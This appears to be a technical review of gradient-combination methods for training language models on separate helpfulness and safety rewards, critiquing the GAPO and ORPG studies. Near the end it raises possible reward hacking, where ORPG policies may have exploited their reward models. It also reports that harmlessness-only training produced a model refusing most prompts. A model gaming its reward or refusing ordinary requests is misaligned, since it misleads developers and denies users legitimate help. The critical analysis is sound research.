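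Their theoretical argument for changing the weights is that a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inward, because some other point always has a higher total. This is true, but language models may not have such fronts. Suppose a developer picks one of two models at random to answer each prompt. The expected rewards of this mixture lie on the straight line between those of the two models, so a front that includes such mixtures cannot curve inward. A single model that could reproduce the mixture's responses would have the same expected rewards. Inward curves can therefore arise only from limits on what one model can represent or learn.

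The method for developers who have chosen weights uses hypervolume, the volume of the region that the current Pareto front dominates. After each training step it tests the model on validation data and computes ΔHV, the amount by which the new result enlarges this volume. It then multiplies the combined reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

This factor is the same for every response and every reward, so it does not change the balance between rewards. Under standard GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels any common factor.

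Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences between the hypervolume method and fixed weights under GRPO. With the accuracy-focused weights, average accuracy was 0.850 with the method and 0.832 without it, and the method's responses were 82 tokens shorter. Unless their implementation applied the factor after normalization, these differences are chance variation between runs and give a rough idea of how large a gain in this setup must be to suggest a real improvement.

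Later results for dynamic weighting are mixed. Lu and Jiang, who both worked on the original method, compared it with equal fixed weights on smaller models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, final math accuracy was 0.361 with dynamic weights and 0.359 with fixed ones, and both had fallen by about 0.14 from their peaks. On an instruction-following task, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.014. Dynamic weighting did better on Qwen3-1.7B, though only in single runs. All three objectives improved together with dynamic weights, while accuracy declined late in training with fixed ones.

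### ORPG's rule for compatible gradients

Fang and colleagues designed a milder correction for ORPG, which uses PCGrad or one-sided projection when two gradients conflict. When the gradients are compatible, the correction starts from their plain sum, s = g_H + g_S, and turns it slightly toward a reference direction in which the longer gradient counts for less.

The reference comes from partly normalizing the gradients:

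v = g_H / ‖g_H‖^(1 − q) + g_S / ‖g_S‖^(1 − q)

With q = 1 this is the plain sum s, and with q = 0 it is the sum of unit gradients. The default, q = 0.5, replaces each gradient's length with its square root, so a gradient that was 16 times as long as the other is only 4 times as long in the reference. ORPG rescales v to the length of s, giving b = ‖s‖ · v / ‖v‖.

It then mixes the two vectors and rescales the result:

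z = (1 − λ cos) · s + λ cos · b

update = ‖s‖ · z / ‖z‖

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The setting λ is the maximum mixing strength, 0.25 by default, and is unrelated to Safe RLHF's multiplier. Fang and colleagues prove that, among all vectors with the same length as s, this update minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to s and b, with weights 1 − λ cos and λ cos respectively.

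The final rescaling gives the update the same length as the plain sum, so the rule changes only its direction. Both gradients keep positive coefficients, so both rewards still rise to first order. If one gradient is zero, ORPG uses the other unchanged.

For g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (1, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.71, so the mixing strength is 0.18. The partly normalized reference is (2.84, 0.84), which becomes (4.89, 1.45) after rescaling. Mixing this with the plain sum, (5, 1), and rescaling gives an update of about (4.98, 1.08), about one degree away from the plain sum. The table compares this update with GradNorm's after the weights have settled, for a step of length 1.

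| Rule | Safety weight relative to helpfulness | Helpfulness gain | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 3.92 | 1.18 |
| ORPG, default settings | 1.11 | 3.91 | 1.19 |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | 2.83 | 3.70 | 1.31 |
| GradNorm, α = 1, loss ratios 0.5 and 0.9 | 5.09 | 3.49 | 1.36 |

With the default settings, the rule never turns the update by more than about 1.2 degrees, whatever the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them. If the helpfulness gradient were 100 times as long as the safety gradient, at the same angle as in this example, safety would have a relative weight of about 2.5, but its gradient would be so short that the update would turn by only 0.6 degrees.

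The mixing strength also falls to zero as the gradients become perpendicular, so the rule joins smoothly with PCGrad, which reduces to the plain sum there. But among compatible gradients, a long gradient most reduces the gain in the short one's reward when the two are perpendicular. ORPG would change nothing in the opening example of (4, 0) and (0, 1), where safety gained only 24% as much as it could have.

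Fang and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of ORPG's improvement in helpfulness and safety to this rule. Such small turns could add up over many minibatches, because each update changes the responses the model samples next. In the example, though, a plain weighted sum with a fixed safety weight of 1.11 would give the same direction. Fang and colleagues gave both rewards a weight of 1 and did not report a search over fixed weights, so it is unclear whether adapting the weights to each minibatch's gradients was necessary.

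## Do the methods' assumptions hold under PPO and GRPO?

The guarantees for projection, minimum-norm and conflict-averse updates assume that the developer knows the exact objective gradients, moves the parameters along the combined vector itself, and takes only tiny steps. PPO and GRPO meet none of these conditions.

Step length is the simplest of the three. Lu and Jiang give a bound for it. If a reward has gradient g and curvature of at most L, a step of size η along d changes that reward by at least

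η(g · d) − (L/2)η²‖d‖²

The reward is certain to rise only if the step is shorter than 2/L times the reward's gain per unit of distance. In the running example, with g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (−1, 1), safety gains 0.28 per unit of distance under PCGrad and 0.78 under MGDA, so MGDA can take steps almost three times as long and still be certain to raise safety. If a rule leaves one reward with a barely positive gain, that reward is certain to rise only at very low learning rates.

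### Noise and bias

A minibatch gives a noisy estimate of each gradient. When the gradients are simply summed, the noise averages out over many minibatches, leaving the sum of the true gradients. Projection and minimum-norm rules use ratios of inner products to squared lengths, so their average output can differ from their output on the true gradients.

Suppose the helpfulness gradient is known exactly, but half the minibatches give a safety gradient estimate of (−1, 3) and the other half give (−1, −1). These estimates average to the true value, (−1, 1). The table compares the update from the true gradients with the average update over the two kinds of minibatch.

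| Rule | Update from true gradients | Effect on safety | Average update | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | −2 | (3, 1) | −2 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 1 | (2.8, 0.6) | −2.2 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | (0.61, 0.50) | −0.11 |

PCGrad and MGDA both lower safety on average when the gradient estimates are noisy, although each would raise it with the true gradients. This is partly because noise makes gradients look longer than they are, and both rules give a longer gradient less weight. The squared length of the safety estimates averages 6, while the true value is 2. Larger batches reduce this bias by reducing the noise.

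Researchers in multi-objective optimization have proposed three main remedies for gradient noise in the minimum-norm problem. SMG (2021) solves the problem on each minibatch, and its convergence theory requires the error to shrink during training, for example through growing batches. MoCo (2023) keeps a running average of each objective's gradient and uses these smoother averages to adjust the weights a little at each step. SDMGrad (2023) also adjusts the weights gradually, but uses independent minibatches to avoid biased weight updates. The slope of ‖d‖² with respect to one objective's weight is proportional to g_i · d, and estimating both g_i and d from the same minibatch would correlate their errors and bias the product.

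Lu and Jiang describe all three as designed mainly for supervised learning, and their experiments include none of them. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty for MoCo because MoCo's running average includes gradients from earlier versions of the policy, which produced different responses.

PPO's critic also introduces error, because computing a separate gradient for each objective requires separate advantages for helpfulness and safety. If the critic's safety predictions are consistently too high, the safety advantages are too low for every response, and a finite batch does not cancel this error exactly. GRPO avoids this error because it has no critic, but its group mean comes from only a few responses per prompt. Fang and colleagues sampled four in their helpfulness and safety runs.

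### Clipping one objective at a time

Clipping separately for each reward can remove a token from one reward's gradient but leave it in the other's. This changes both the test for conflict between the gradients and the update.

When a token's probability ratio ρ is outside the clipping limits and its helpfulness and safety advantages have opposite signs, the standard clip removes exactly one of the two advantage terms. This changes the token's own contribution to g_H · g_S from negative to zero. If the advantages have the same sign, the clip removes both terms or neither, so the contribution is zero or positive.

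Separate clipping can therefore make two gradients look more compatible than the rewards are. The unclipped term still pushes the token's probability back toward its earlier value, but the disagreement over that token no longer contributes directly to the inner product. Overlap between different tokens' gradients, which is not considered here, can add to the conflict or reduce it.

In the ORPG runs on helpfulness and safety, Fang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into minibatches of 128 and passed over it once, for four updates. The first update involved no clipping. In the other three, the clipping limits on ρ were 0.8 and 1.28, and a token with a negative advantage also stopped contributing to the gradient once ρ passed 3.

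Lu and Jiang prove that if an unclipped step would raise a reward, then to first order the clipped step will not lower it, provided that the part of the gradient removed by clipping is small compared with the gain. Their result covers a natural-gradient step on a single combined score. Such a step rescales the update according to how strongly the parameters affect response probabilities. In their mathematics experiments, accuracy losses followed much the same pattern across models with and without clipping.

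In the running example, CAGrad with c = 0.5 raises safety by only 0.08 per unit of distance, so clipping would not have to remove much to turn that gain into a loss. MGDA has a larger margin in the same example, but its shared gain also shrinks to zero as the gradients approach opposite directions.

### The KL penalty

ORPG combines the reward gradients before subtracting the KL penalty's gradient, so the final update may lower one reward even when the combined reward gradient would raise both.

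For example, PCGrad's update in the running example is (2, 3), which raises safety at a rate of 1. If the penalty adds (0, −2), the final update is (2, 1) and safety falls at a rate of 1. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, so it tends to oppose what training has achieved. If training has made the model much safer, the penalty will probably lower safety.

This may be acceptable, since the developer added the penalty to limit such changes. But the guarantee then also requires the combined reward gradient to raise each reward by more than the penalty lowers it. Lu and Jiang state the same condition for natural-gradient steps.

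Putting the penalty into both rewards before combining them does not solve the problem. If the penalty adds the same vector k to both gradients, their inner product changes by

k · (g_H + g_S) + ‖k‖²

The second term is always positive, so a strong enough penalty makes any two rewards look compatible. A weaker penalty can make them look less compatible if its gradient opposes the sum of the reward gradients. To measure conflict between the reward models themselves, a developer has to leave the penalty out, as Fang and colleagues did for helpfulness and safety.

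### Adam changes the direction

Most language-model training uses the Adam optimizer or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Relative to its current gradient, a parameter therefore moves less if its gradients are usually large and more if they are usually small. Adam makes this adjustment after the gradient rule has computed a direction.

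At the first step, each parameter has only one gradient in its history, so Adam's division leaves only that gradient's sign. In the running example, the plain sum is (3, 1), PCGrad gives (2, 3) and MGDA gives (0.15, 0.77). Adam turns all three into the same step, along (1, 1), which raises helpfulness and leaves safety unchanged.

Optimizer steps applied after gradient surgery can reverse its intended effect. Adam, ignoring momentum, divides each component of the update by the typical size of that parameter's past gradients. If those sizes were 0.5 for the first parameter and 3 for the second, Adam would change PCGrad's update from (2, 3) to (4, 1). Safety would then fall at a rate of 3 instead of rising at a rate of 1.

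Averaging recent gradients also dilutes each correction. With the usual setting of 0.9, which Fang and colleagues used, the current minibatch supplies a tenth of the average once training is under way. If gradients conflict in one minibatch but not in the previous ones, most of the step still comes from the earlier gradients.

Adam also cancels constant scaling of the gradient. When two conflicting gradients are equally long, PCGrad lengthens their sum without changing its direction. If it does so by a roughly constant factor across steps, Adam divides that factor out and the projection has almost no effect. For the same reason, short MGDA updates need not slow training much if they are consistently short. Gradient-norm clipping, which ORPG applies before AdamW, shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so it cannot by itself turn an improvement in an objective into a decline.

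A developer could correct for Adam's rescaling by multiplying each parameter's entry in both gradients by the square root of Adam's scaling factor, combining the results with the gradient rule, and multiplying by the same square root again. In the example, this correction raises PCGrad's safety coefficient from 3 to 4.4. The step becomes (1.14, 1.48), and both rewards rise. The guarantee would still not cover the running average of past updates.

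ORPG does not include this correction. Fang and colleagues say that the guarantee for one-sided projection applies to the combined reward gradient before regularization and the optimizer's update.

### What the cosine measures

When both reward models score the same responses, the two gradients contain the same vectors with different multipliers. Let u_i be the gradient of the log-probability of response i, and let a_i and b_i be its helpfulness and safety advantages. Before any clipping, a batch of N responses gives

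g_H = (1/N) Σ a_i u_i and g_S = (1/N) Σ b_i u_i

Their inner product is a sum over all pairs of responses:

g_H · g_S = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i · u_j)

Suppose that the gradients of different responses are nearly perpendicular and that all of them have similar lengths. The terms with i ≠ j then almost vanish, and the common length cancels from the cosine similarity:

cos ≈ Σ a_i b_i / √(Σ a_i² · Σ b_i²)

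GRPO's advantages average to zero, so the right-hand side is the correlation between the two sets of advantages. Under these assumptions, the cosine depends mostly on whether the reward models prefer the same responses and very little on the policy's parameters. The numerator resembles Lu and Jiang's covariance test.

Neither assumption holds exactly. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients if the loss sums or averages over tokens, so a detailed answer can affect the update more than a short refusal. The gradients of different responses also overlap. If the responses in a group have equal weight, any gradient component they all share cancels because their advantages sum to zero. But refusals of many different requests may use similar words, and the overlap between their gradients does not cancel.

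Such overlaps matter more in large batches. In a batch of 512 responses, each gradient has one inner product with itself and 511 with other gradients, so a systematic overlap of about 0.2% of a typical squared length could contribute as much as the terms with i = j. The correlation is a good approximation only while the overlaps are small or mostly cancel.

Under this approximation, the choice of prompts matters. For the borderline request described earlier, a full answer scored 3 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and a refusal scored 0 and 1, so the correlation between the two rewards is −1. If partial answers scoring 2 and 1 are added, and all three kinds of response are equally common, the correlation weakens only to −0.76. For a recipe or a grammar question, the same reward models might both score the clearer, more polite response higher, which would make the correlation positive.

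Under GRPO's normalization, if both rewards vary on every prompt, the batch cosine is roughly the average within-prompt correlation between the two rewards. Suppose this correlation is 0.3 on ordinary prompts and −0.8 on borderline ones. If 4% of prompts are borderline, the batch cosine is about 0.26, so PCGrad makes no correction. The batch gradients conflict only when more than about 27% of prompts are borderline.

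A test on the whole batch can thus miss conflict on the prompts where safety matters most. The combined step may raise the average safety score by improving ordinary answers that were already harmless, while making answers to borderline requests less safe. For projection to address those requests, a developer would need to give them a larger share of the batch or test them separately.

### Measured conflict rates

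In the ORPG runs, Fang and colleagues measured gradients directly, using a helpfulness reward model and a safety cost model. They trained on about 51,000 prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and recorded the gradients over 100 training steps. The table shows the average cosine in each third of training. They recorded no conflict before step 67 in any run.

| Update rule | Cosine, steps 1–33 | Cosine, steps 34–66 | Cosine, steps 67–100 | Conflict rate, steps 67–100 |
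|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.523 | 0% |
| PCGrad | 0.690 | 0.616 | 0.522 | 0% |
| ORPG without projection | 0.661 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 12.5% |
| Full ORPG | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.265 | 19.1% |

In the PCGrad runs, the gradients never conflicted, so every update used their plain sum. Any difference between these runs' final scores and those of the plain-sum runs must therefore be due to chance.

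Over all of training, full ORPG projected gradients in 6.5% of cases, all of them in the last third. Conflict appeared only in the two variants that used ORPG's rule for compatible gradients, which also reached the highest training rewards. This may be because these policies had already made most of the changes that both reward models favored, so a larger share of the remaining differences between responses involved a trade-off. The cosine also fell steadily in the plain-sum runs, so longer training might have produced conflict there too.

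The root-mean-square size of the helpfulness advantages in the ORPG runs also rose, from 0.49 in the first third of training to 0.86 in the last. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy was learning effectively from the helpfulness reward. The increase could also partly reflect falling agreement between the reward models, because their normalization divides both sets of advantages by the standard deviation of their sum, which is smaller when the two sets disagree. If both rewards vary equally and their correlation is r, each set has a root-mean-square size of 1/√(2 + 2r), which is 0.5 when the rewards agree perfectly and 0.71 when they are uncorrelated.

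Conflict was much more persistent in a system that trains one model for two roles. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by querying a database. The model first selects the relevant columns (the retriever role), then writes a query using only those columns (the generator role). When they trained both roles without PCGrad, the share of gradient pairs with a negative cosine stayed high throughout training.

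The two roles share parameters but have different prompts, responses and rewards, so the argument about correlated advantages does not apply. No response appears in both gradients, so their inner product contains only overlaps between the gradients of different responses. If these overlaps were random, the cosine would be close to zero and negative about half the time. The conflict rate can therefore be high even when the roles don't strongly oppose each other, and PCGrad barely changes gradients that are almost perpendicular.

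Projection may still have helped here. Removing it lowered accuracy on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 database questions, from 65.3% to 63.2%, a difference of about 32 questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between the two roles. The conflict rate alone does not show how strongly the gradients opposed each other.

Lu and Jiang found little conflict when several rewards scored the same responses. They tracked the cosine between each pair of objective gradients on three models. The cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved toward zero during training, although some rewards still declined in their experiments. The cosines would also move toward zero if one reward approached its maximum, because few responses would then differ on it.

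Their results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, show why the sign of the covariance alone can mislead. On 43.9% of training prompts, the harmlessness reward had a negative covariance with the weighted total. But its average covariance was zero to the reported precision, because the untrained model already scored almost the maximum. Many of the negative signs probably came from tiny differences between harmless responses. The 43.9% figure is also weak evidence about conflict between learned helpfulness and safety rewards, because the helpfulness reward was a capped word count and the harmlessness classifier scored toxic language rather than compliance with dangerous requests.

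None of these experiments measured that conflict on adversarial or red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers. The approximation suggests that conflict would be most common on these prompts. A developer can estimate it roughly without computing gradients by sampling several responses to each prompt, scoring them with both reward models, converting the scores to advantages as in training, and correlating the two sets of advantages.

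## What do helpfulness and safety experiments report?

Two studies have tested gradient rules on policies trained with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Li and colleagues tested MGDA and their own rescaled version of it, GAPO, with PPO. Fang and colleagues tested their own method, ORPG, along with PCGrad and CAGrad, using a GRPO-type objective. Each team reports that its own method beat the alternatives on both rewards. The two studies used different reward models and have no baseline in common, so their scores do not show whether GAPO or ORPG is better.

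### GAPO on Mistral-7B

Li and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on instructions. They took the reward model and cost model from Safe RLHF and reversed the sign of the cost so that higher scores mean less harm. Both models had been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 preference entries with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the policy on prompts from the same dataset.

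The comparison included Safe RLHF, plain MGDA, two policies trained on a single reward, and Fast RL, which adapts the reward weights during training and here started from equal weights. The test set had about 8,200 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and 8,550 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. The table gives average scores, and the third column of numbers gives the percentage of responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that the cost model rated harmless.

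| Method | PKU helpful | PKU harmless | PKU % harmless | HH helpful | HH harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
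| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness compete in this setup. Training on helpfulness alone made the model far more harmful, and training on harmlessness alone made it refuse most prompts. But Fast RL, MGDA and GAPO all raised both scores well above those of the starting model, so the objectives are not completely opposed.

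GAPO with p = 1 beat Safe RLHF, Fast RL and MGDA on both helpfulness and harmlessness on both test sets. This is better evidence than the average of the two scores, which Li and colleagues also report, because the average depends on each scoring model's units. For example, GAPO with p = 2 has a higher average than p = 1 on HH-RLHF, but the order would reverse if a point of harmlessness counted for more than 1.3 points of helpfulness.

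On PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO scored 1.98 points higher than MGDA in harmlessness but only 0.14 points higher in helpfulness. The share of harmless responses rose by about four percentage points, but roughly one response in six was still harmful.

Li and colleagues report one score per method, with no estimate of variation between training runs. They tested only one starting model and acknowledge that others may begin with a different balance of abilities, which could affect the results.

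### Weak baselines and a possible missing penalty

Safe RLHF's low scores are weak evidence about constrained training in general. Li and colleagues limited the average cost to zero, which the starting model already met with an average cost of −1.78. They suspect that the multiplier therefore fell quickly and gave harmlessness too little weight. Dai and colleagues had used a margin of 3 in their later training rounds. With that margin, the starting model would have violated the limit and the multiplier would have risen.

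The Safe RLHF policy satisfied its safety constraint on average, yet nearly a third of its responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this weakness of average constraints "safety compensation".

Safe RLHF also scored low on helpfulness, at 5.02 compared with 9.52 for helpfulness-only training. A loose limit doesn't explain this, because training should then have traded some harmlessness for helpfulness until the average cost approached zero. The average cost ended at −1.83 instead. The run may have been too short, or the multiplier may not have worked as intended.

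The table also has no policy trained on a fixed weighted sum. Fast RL is the closest substitute, but its weights change during training. The paper compares fixed weights only with P-GAPO, the version that accepts user weights.

The inconsistencies in the GAPO appendix also make the scores harder to interpret. If the code followed the appendix, GAPO with p = 1 was an equal-weight sum, and the two KL penalties had opposite signs, so they canceled except for any effects of clipping.

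Li and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.05 for all methods. If GAPO was trained without the KL penalty, its policy could have moved further from the starting model and reached higher reward-model scores, so the missing penalty might explain some or all of GAPO's advantage.

### Judgments by GPT-4o

Li and colleagues trained and scored the policies with the same reward and cost models, so a policy that exploited the models' errors would have looked successful. They therefore also had GPT-4o compare each policy's responses with the starting model's. They used 129 ordinary AlpacaEval prompts to judge helpfulness and 83 red-team prompts to judge harmlessness.

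GPT-4o rated GAPO with p = 1 above Safe RLHF. It also rated GAPO competitive with the single-reward policies on both helpfulness and harmlessness. These ratings are the best evidence that GAPO's gains were not just an artifact of its reward models.

These results are also imprecise. Li and colleagues report them only in charts, without significance tests. For a win rate near 50%, sampling error alone would be about 4 percentage points with 129 prompts and 5 with 83. The criteria for judging harmlessness also included giving more helpful information once a response was safe, so the harmlessness comparison partly measures helpfulness.

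GPT-4o preferred p = 1 to p = 2 by a wide margin, although the reward models had scored the two versions similarly and gave p = 2 the higher average on HH-RLHF. Li and colleagues take GPT-4o's preference as support for scaling gradients to length 1. The disagreement also shows that differences in reward-model scores can be a poor guide to how another judge will rank the policies.

One of the paper's examples shows that a helpfulness score may be a poor measure of accuracy. A user asks for help finding the area of a 20-sided die. With edges of length 1, the surface area is about 8.66, but none of the seven models gives a correct answer. Most use the formula for a flat polygon with 20 sides. GAPO with p = 1 correctly describes the faces as triangles but makes an arithmetic error and gets 43.3.

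In another example, a user asks for a subtle insult about someone's appearance. The long refusal printed for GAPO with p = 2 matches the starting model's word for word. This may be a copying error; otherwise, training did not change that answer.

### P-GAPO and weighted sums

Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with ordinary weighted sums at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They report that P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, while weighted sums did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. They suggest that when one objective matters much more than the other, a weighted sum can pursue it directly without having to balance the two.

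These comparisons at matching weights are hard to interpret because a weight of 0.4 has a different effect in each method. A weighted sum multiplies the original rewards by the weights, so a longer gradient still has more influence. P-GAPO first scales both gradients to length 1, so the weights alone determine their influence.

In the running example, the helpfulness gradient (4, 0) is 2.83 times as long as the safety gradient (−1, 1). The table gives the weight that an ordinary weighted sum would need to move in the same direction as P-GAPO.

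| Helpfulness weight in P-GAPO | Equivalent weight in an ordinary sum |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 |

At a helpfulness weight of 0.4, the ordinary sum is (1, 0.6), which raises helpfulness and lowers safety. P-GAPO with the same weight moves along about (−0.02, 0.42), which slightly lowers helpfulness and raises safety. These are different trade-offs, and neither is better. The relationship between the two sets of weights depends on the lengths of the gradients.

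A fair comparison therefore has to use whole Pareto fronts, checking which method can reach the higher level of safety at each level of helpfulness, whatever weights produced it. Li and colleagues plot such fronts and conclude that P-GAPO's is better overall, though weighted sums did slightly better toward the ends. They used only four weightings per method and didn't repeat runs, so the plot can't show whether a weighted sum with intermediate weights would have matched P-GAPO in the middle.

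Rewarded soups, a method that averages the parameters of the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only policies, did clearly worse in the plot. The fronts of P-GAPO and weighted sums, which both train on the two rewards together, dominated it completely.

### ORPG on Qwen3-4B

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on general instructions from Alpaca. They scored responses with a reward model and a cost model, both 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models from the ModelScope account Artessay. During training, they calibrated both scores using 512 separate prompts and weighted the two rewards equally.

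The test set contains 512 prompts from Alpaca, 8,520 from HH-RLHF and 8,211 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Results from the three sets were averaged with equal weight, and the table shows the mean and standard deviation of these averages over three training runs.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the summed reward | 5.107 ± 0.028 | 6.411 ± 0.038 |
| GDPO | 5.174 ± 0.005 | 6.435 ± 0.047 |
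| GD²PO | 5.168 ± 0.005 | 6.458 ± 0.013 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.193 ± 0.073 | 6.695 ± 0.085 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 ± 0.062 | 6.710 ± 0.032 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 ± 0.002 | 6.626 ± 0.002 |
| Aligned-MTL | 5.065 ± 0.002 | 6.501 ± 0.005 |
| ORPG without projection | 5.563 ± 0.001 | 6.859 ± 0.001 |
| Full ORPG | 5.589 ± 0.0004 | 6.904 ± 0.001 |

GDPO and GD²PO adjust the advantages of the two rewards before computing a single gradient. The methods below them in the table compute a separate gradient for each reward. Aligned-MTL, another rule from multi-task learning, transforms the gradients to make them more balanced and less opposed.

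The reward gradients never conflicted in the PCGrad runs, so PCGrad's small lead over the plain sum is only variation between runs. CAGrad's scores differ from the plain sum's by less than one standard deviation of the plain-sum runs. Neither result is much evidence of how PCGrad or CAGrad would perform with rewards that conflict more often.

### Sources of ORPG's gain

ORPG scored 0.48 points above GRPO on helpfulness and 0.49 on harmlessness. Simply adding the separate gradients accounts for 0.09 of the helpfulness gain and 0.28 of the harmlessness gain, so more than half of the harmlessness gain required no other rule for combining them.

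Differences in clipping and normalization could explain this part of the gain. The plain sum clips each reward's objective separately and divides both sets of advantages by a common scale computed over many prompts. GRPO clips once and uses a separate scale for each prompt. Fang and colleagues did not vary these choices one at a time.

Most of the remaining gain came from ORPG's rule for compatible gradients, which reduces the influence of the longer one. Without projection, this rule scored 0.37 points above the plain sum on helpfulness and 0.16 on harmlessness. Adding projection raised the scores by another 0.03 and 0.05, respectively. The study therefore supports rebalancing more than projection, which is gradient surgery in the narrow sense.

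The rebalancing rule turns each update by at most about 1.2 degrees, so its large effect is hard to explain. Small turns could have accumulated over 100 steps of four updates each, but other results don't suggest that they did so steadily.

Fang and colleagues also varied λ, the maximum mixing strength. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.125 roughly halves the maximum turn, yet ORPG kept 73% of its helpfulness gain and 53% of its harmlessness gain over the plain sum. Doubling λ to 0.5 lowered both scores slightly. The training rewards, too, diverged mainly in the middle and later stages, especially around steps 60 to 80.

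Over the last 20 steps, ORPG's average training rewards were 1.52 for helpfulness and 2.01 for harmlessness, compared with 1.15 and 1.74 for the plain sum. One possible explanation is that the small turns led the policy to a different style of response that both reward models scored highly, and ordinary training then reinforced it. If so, the plain sum might have found the same style with more steps or slightly different weights. A longer plain-sum run would help show whether ORPG reached a better trade-off or only reached the same one sooner.

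Fang and colleagues tested five settings of ORPG on the same test sets as the main comparison, and the default scored best. Choosing a setting this way could inflate ORPG's lead, but only modestly, because even its lowest scores, 5.48 and 6.81, were above those of every method in the table that is not a version of ORPG.

### What the ORPG scores measure

ORPG improved harmlessness least on PKU-SafeRLHF, the test set built specifically for safety. The table shows its gains over GRPO on each set.

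| Test set | Helpfulness gain | Harmlessness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The harmlessness gain was largest on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. HH-RLHF also contains many ordinary requests, and Li and colleagues assigned almost three quarters of its test prompts to their helpfulness evaluation. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GRPO had already raised harmlessness from 6.40 to 6.94, and ORPG reached 6.97.

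The cost model may have been close to its maximum score on PKU-SafeRLHF, leaving little room for improvement. But the results give little evidence that ORPG made responses to dangerous requests much safer than GRPO did. On ordinary requests, a higher harmlessness score may reflect tone or caution more than a reduction in real harm.

The ORPG results also call for caution because they vary so little between runs. When Fang and colleagues evaluated the untrained model three times on PKU-SafeRLHF, its average harmlessness score had a standard deviation of 0.004, even though only the sampled responses changed. The standard deviation across the three ORPG runs was 0.0002, even though each run was trained separately and evaluated on fresh samples.

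A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, but this one is only one-twentieth of the ordinary sampling variation in the starting model. The ORPG policies may have learned to give responses that almost always receive nearly the same score, or the reported figures may contain an error. The paper does not explain the small spread or include sample responses, so readers cannot check whether the policies had become unusually uniform.

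Uniform, high-scoring responses can be a sign of reward hacking, and the setup offered little protection against it. Training had no KL penalty, and the reward and cost models used in training also scored the policies on the test prompts. Neither people nor an independent model judged the responses, so the higher scores do not show that users would find ORPG's answers more helpful or safer.

### Replications and related studies

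No independent group appears to have replicated the GAPO or ORPG results. Other researchers have had little time to replicate ORPG's, since its paper dates from September 2026 at the earliest. Work with separate helpfulness and safety models is more common than these two studies suggest, but Peng and colleagues note that it often treats safety as a constraint.

He and Maghsudi (2025) report the closest related experiments in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with a variant of PPO, using rewards for harmlessness, humor, sentiment and response length, but none for helpfulness. Their method, PAMA, sets the reward weights from advantages and so avoids computing a separate gradient for each reward.

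He and Maghsudi trained the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on movie-review text with rewards for sentiment and length. Over eight trials, PAMA did better on both rewards than a fixed weighted sum, while MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA that needs less computation, did no better than the weighted sum. The model was much smaller and the rewards were different from those in the experiment where GAPO beat MGDA on helpfulness and safety, so these results do not confirm or contradict that finding.

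## Do the gains hold against tuned weights and on other tasks?

Neither the GAPO nor the ORPG study compared its method with a tuned weighted sum of the two rewards. Multi-task learning had the same gap in its evidence. Several papers reported that PCGrad, MGDA and similar optimizers beat simply adding the losses, but when other researchers repeated such comparisons with stronger baselines, starting in 2022, most of the gains disappeared.

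### The dispute in multi-task learning

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every task equal weight instead of tuning the weights. They used ordinary regularization, such as dropout, to limit overfitting, both for this baseline and for the specialized optimizers. On three image datasets, MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods did not consistently beat the equal-weight sum. One of those other methods, random loss weighting, draws new task weights at random at every step, and it did about as well as the methods that measure gradients.

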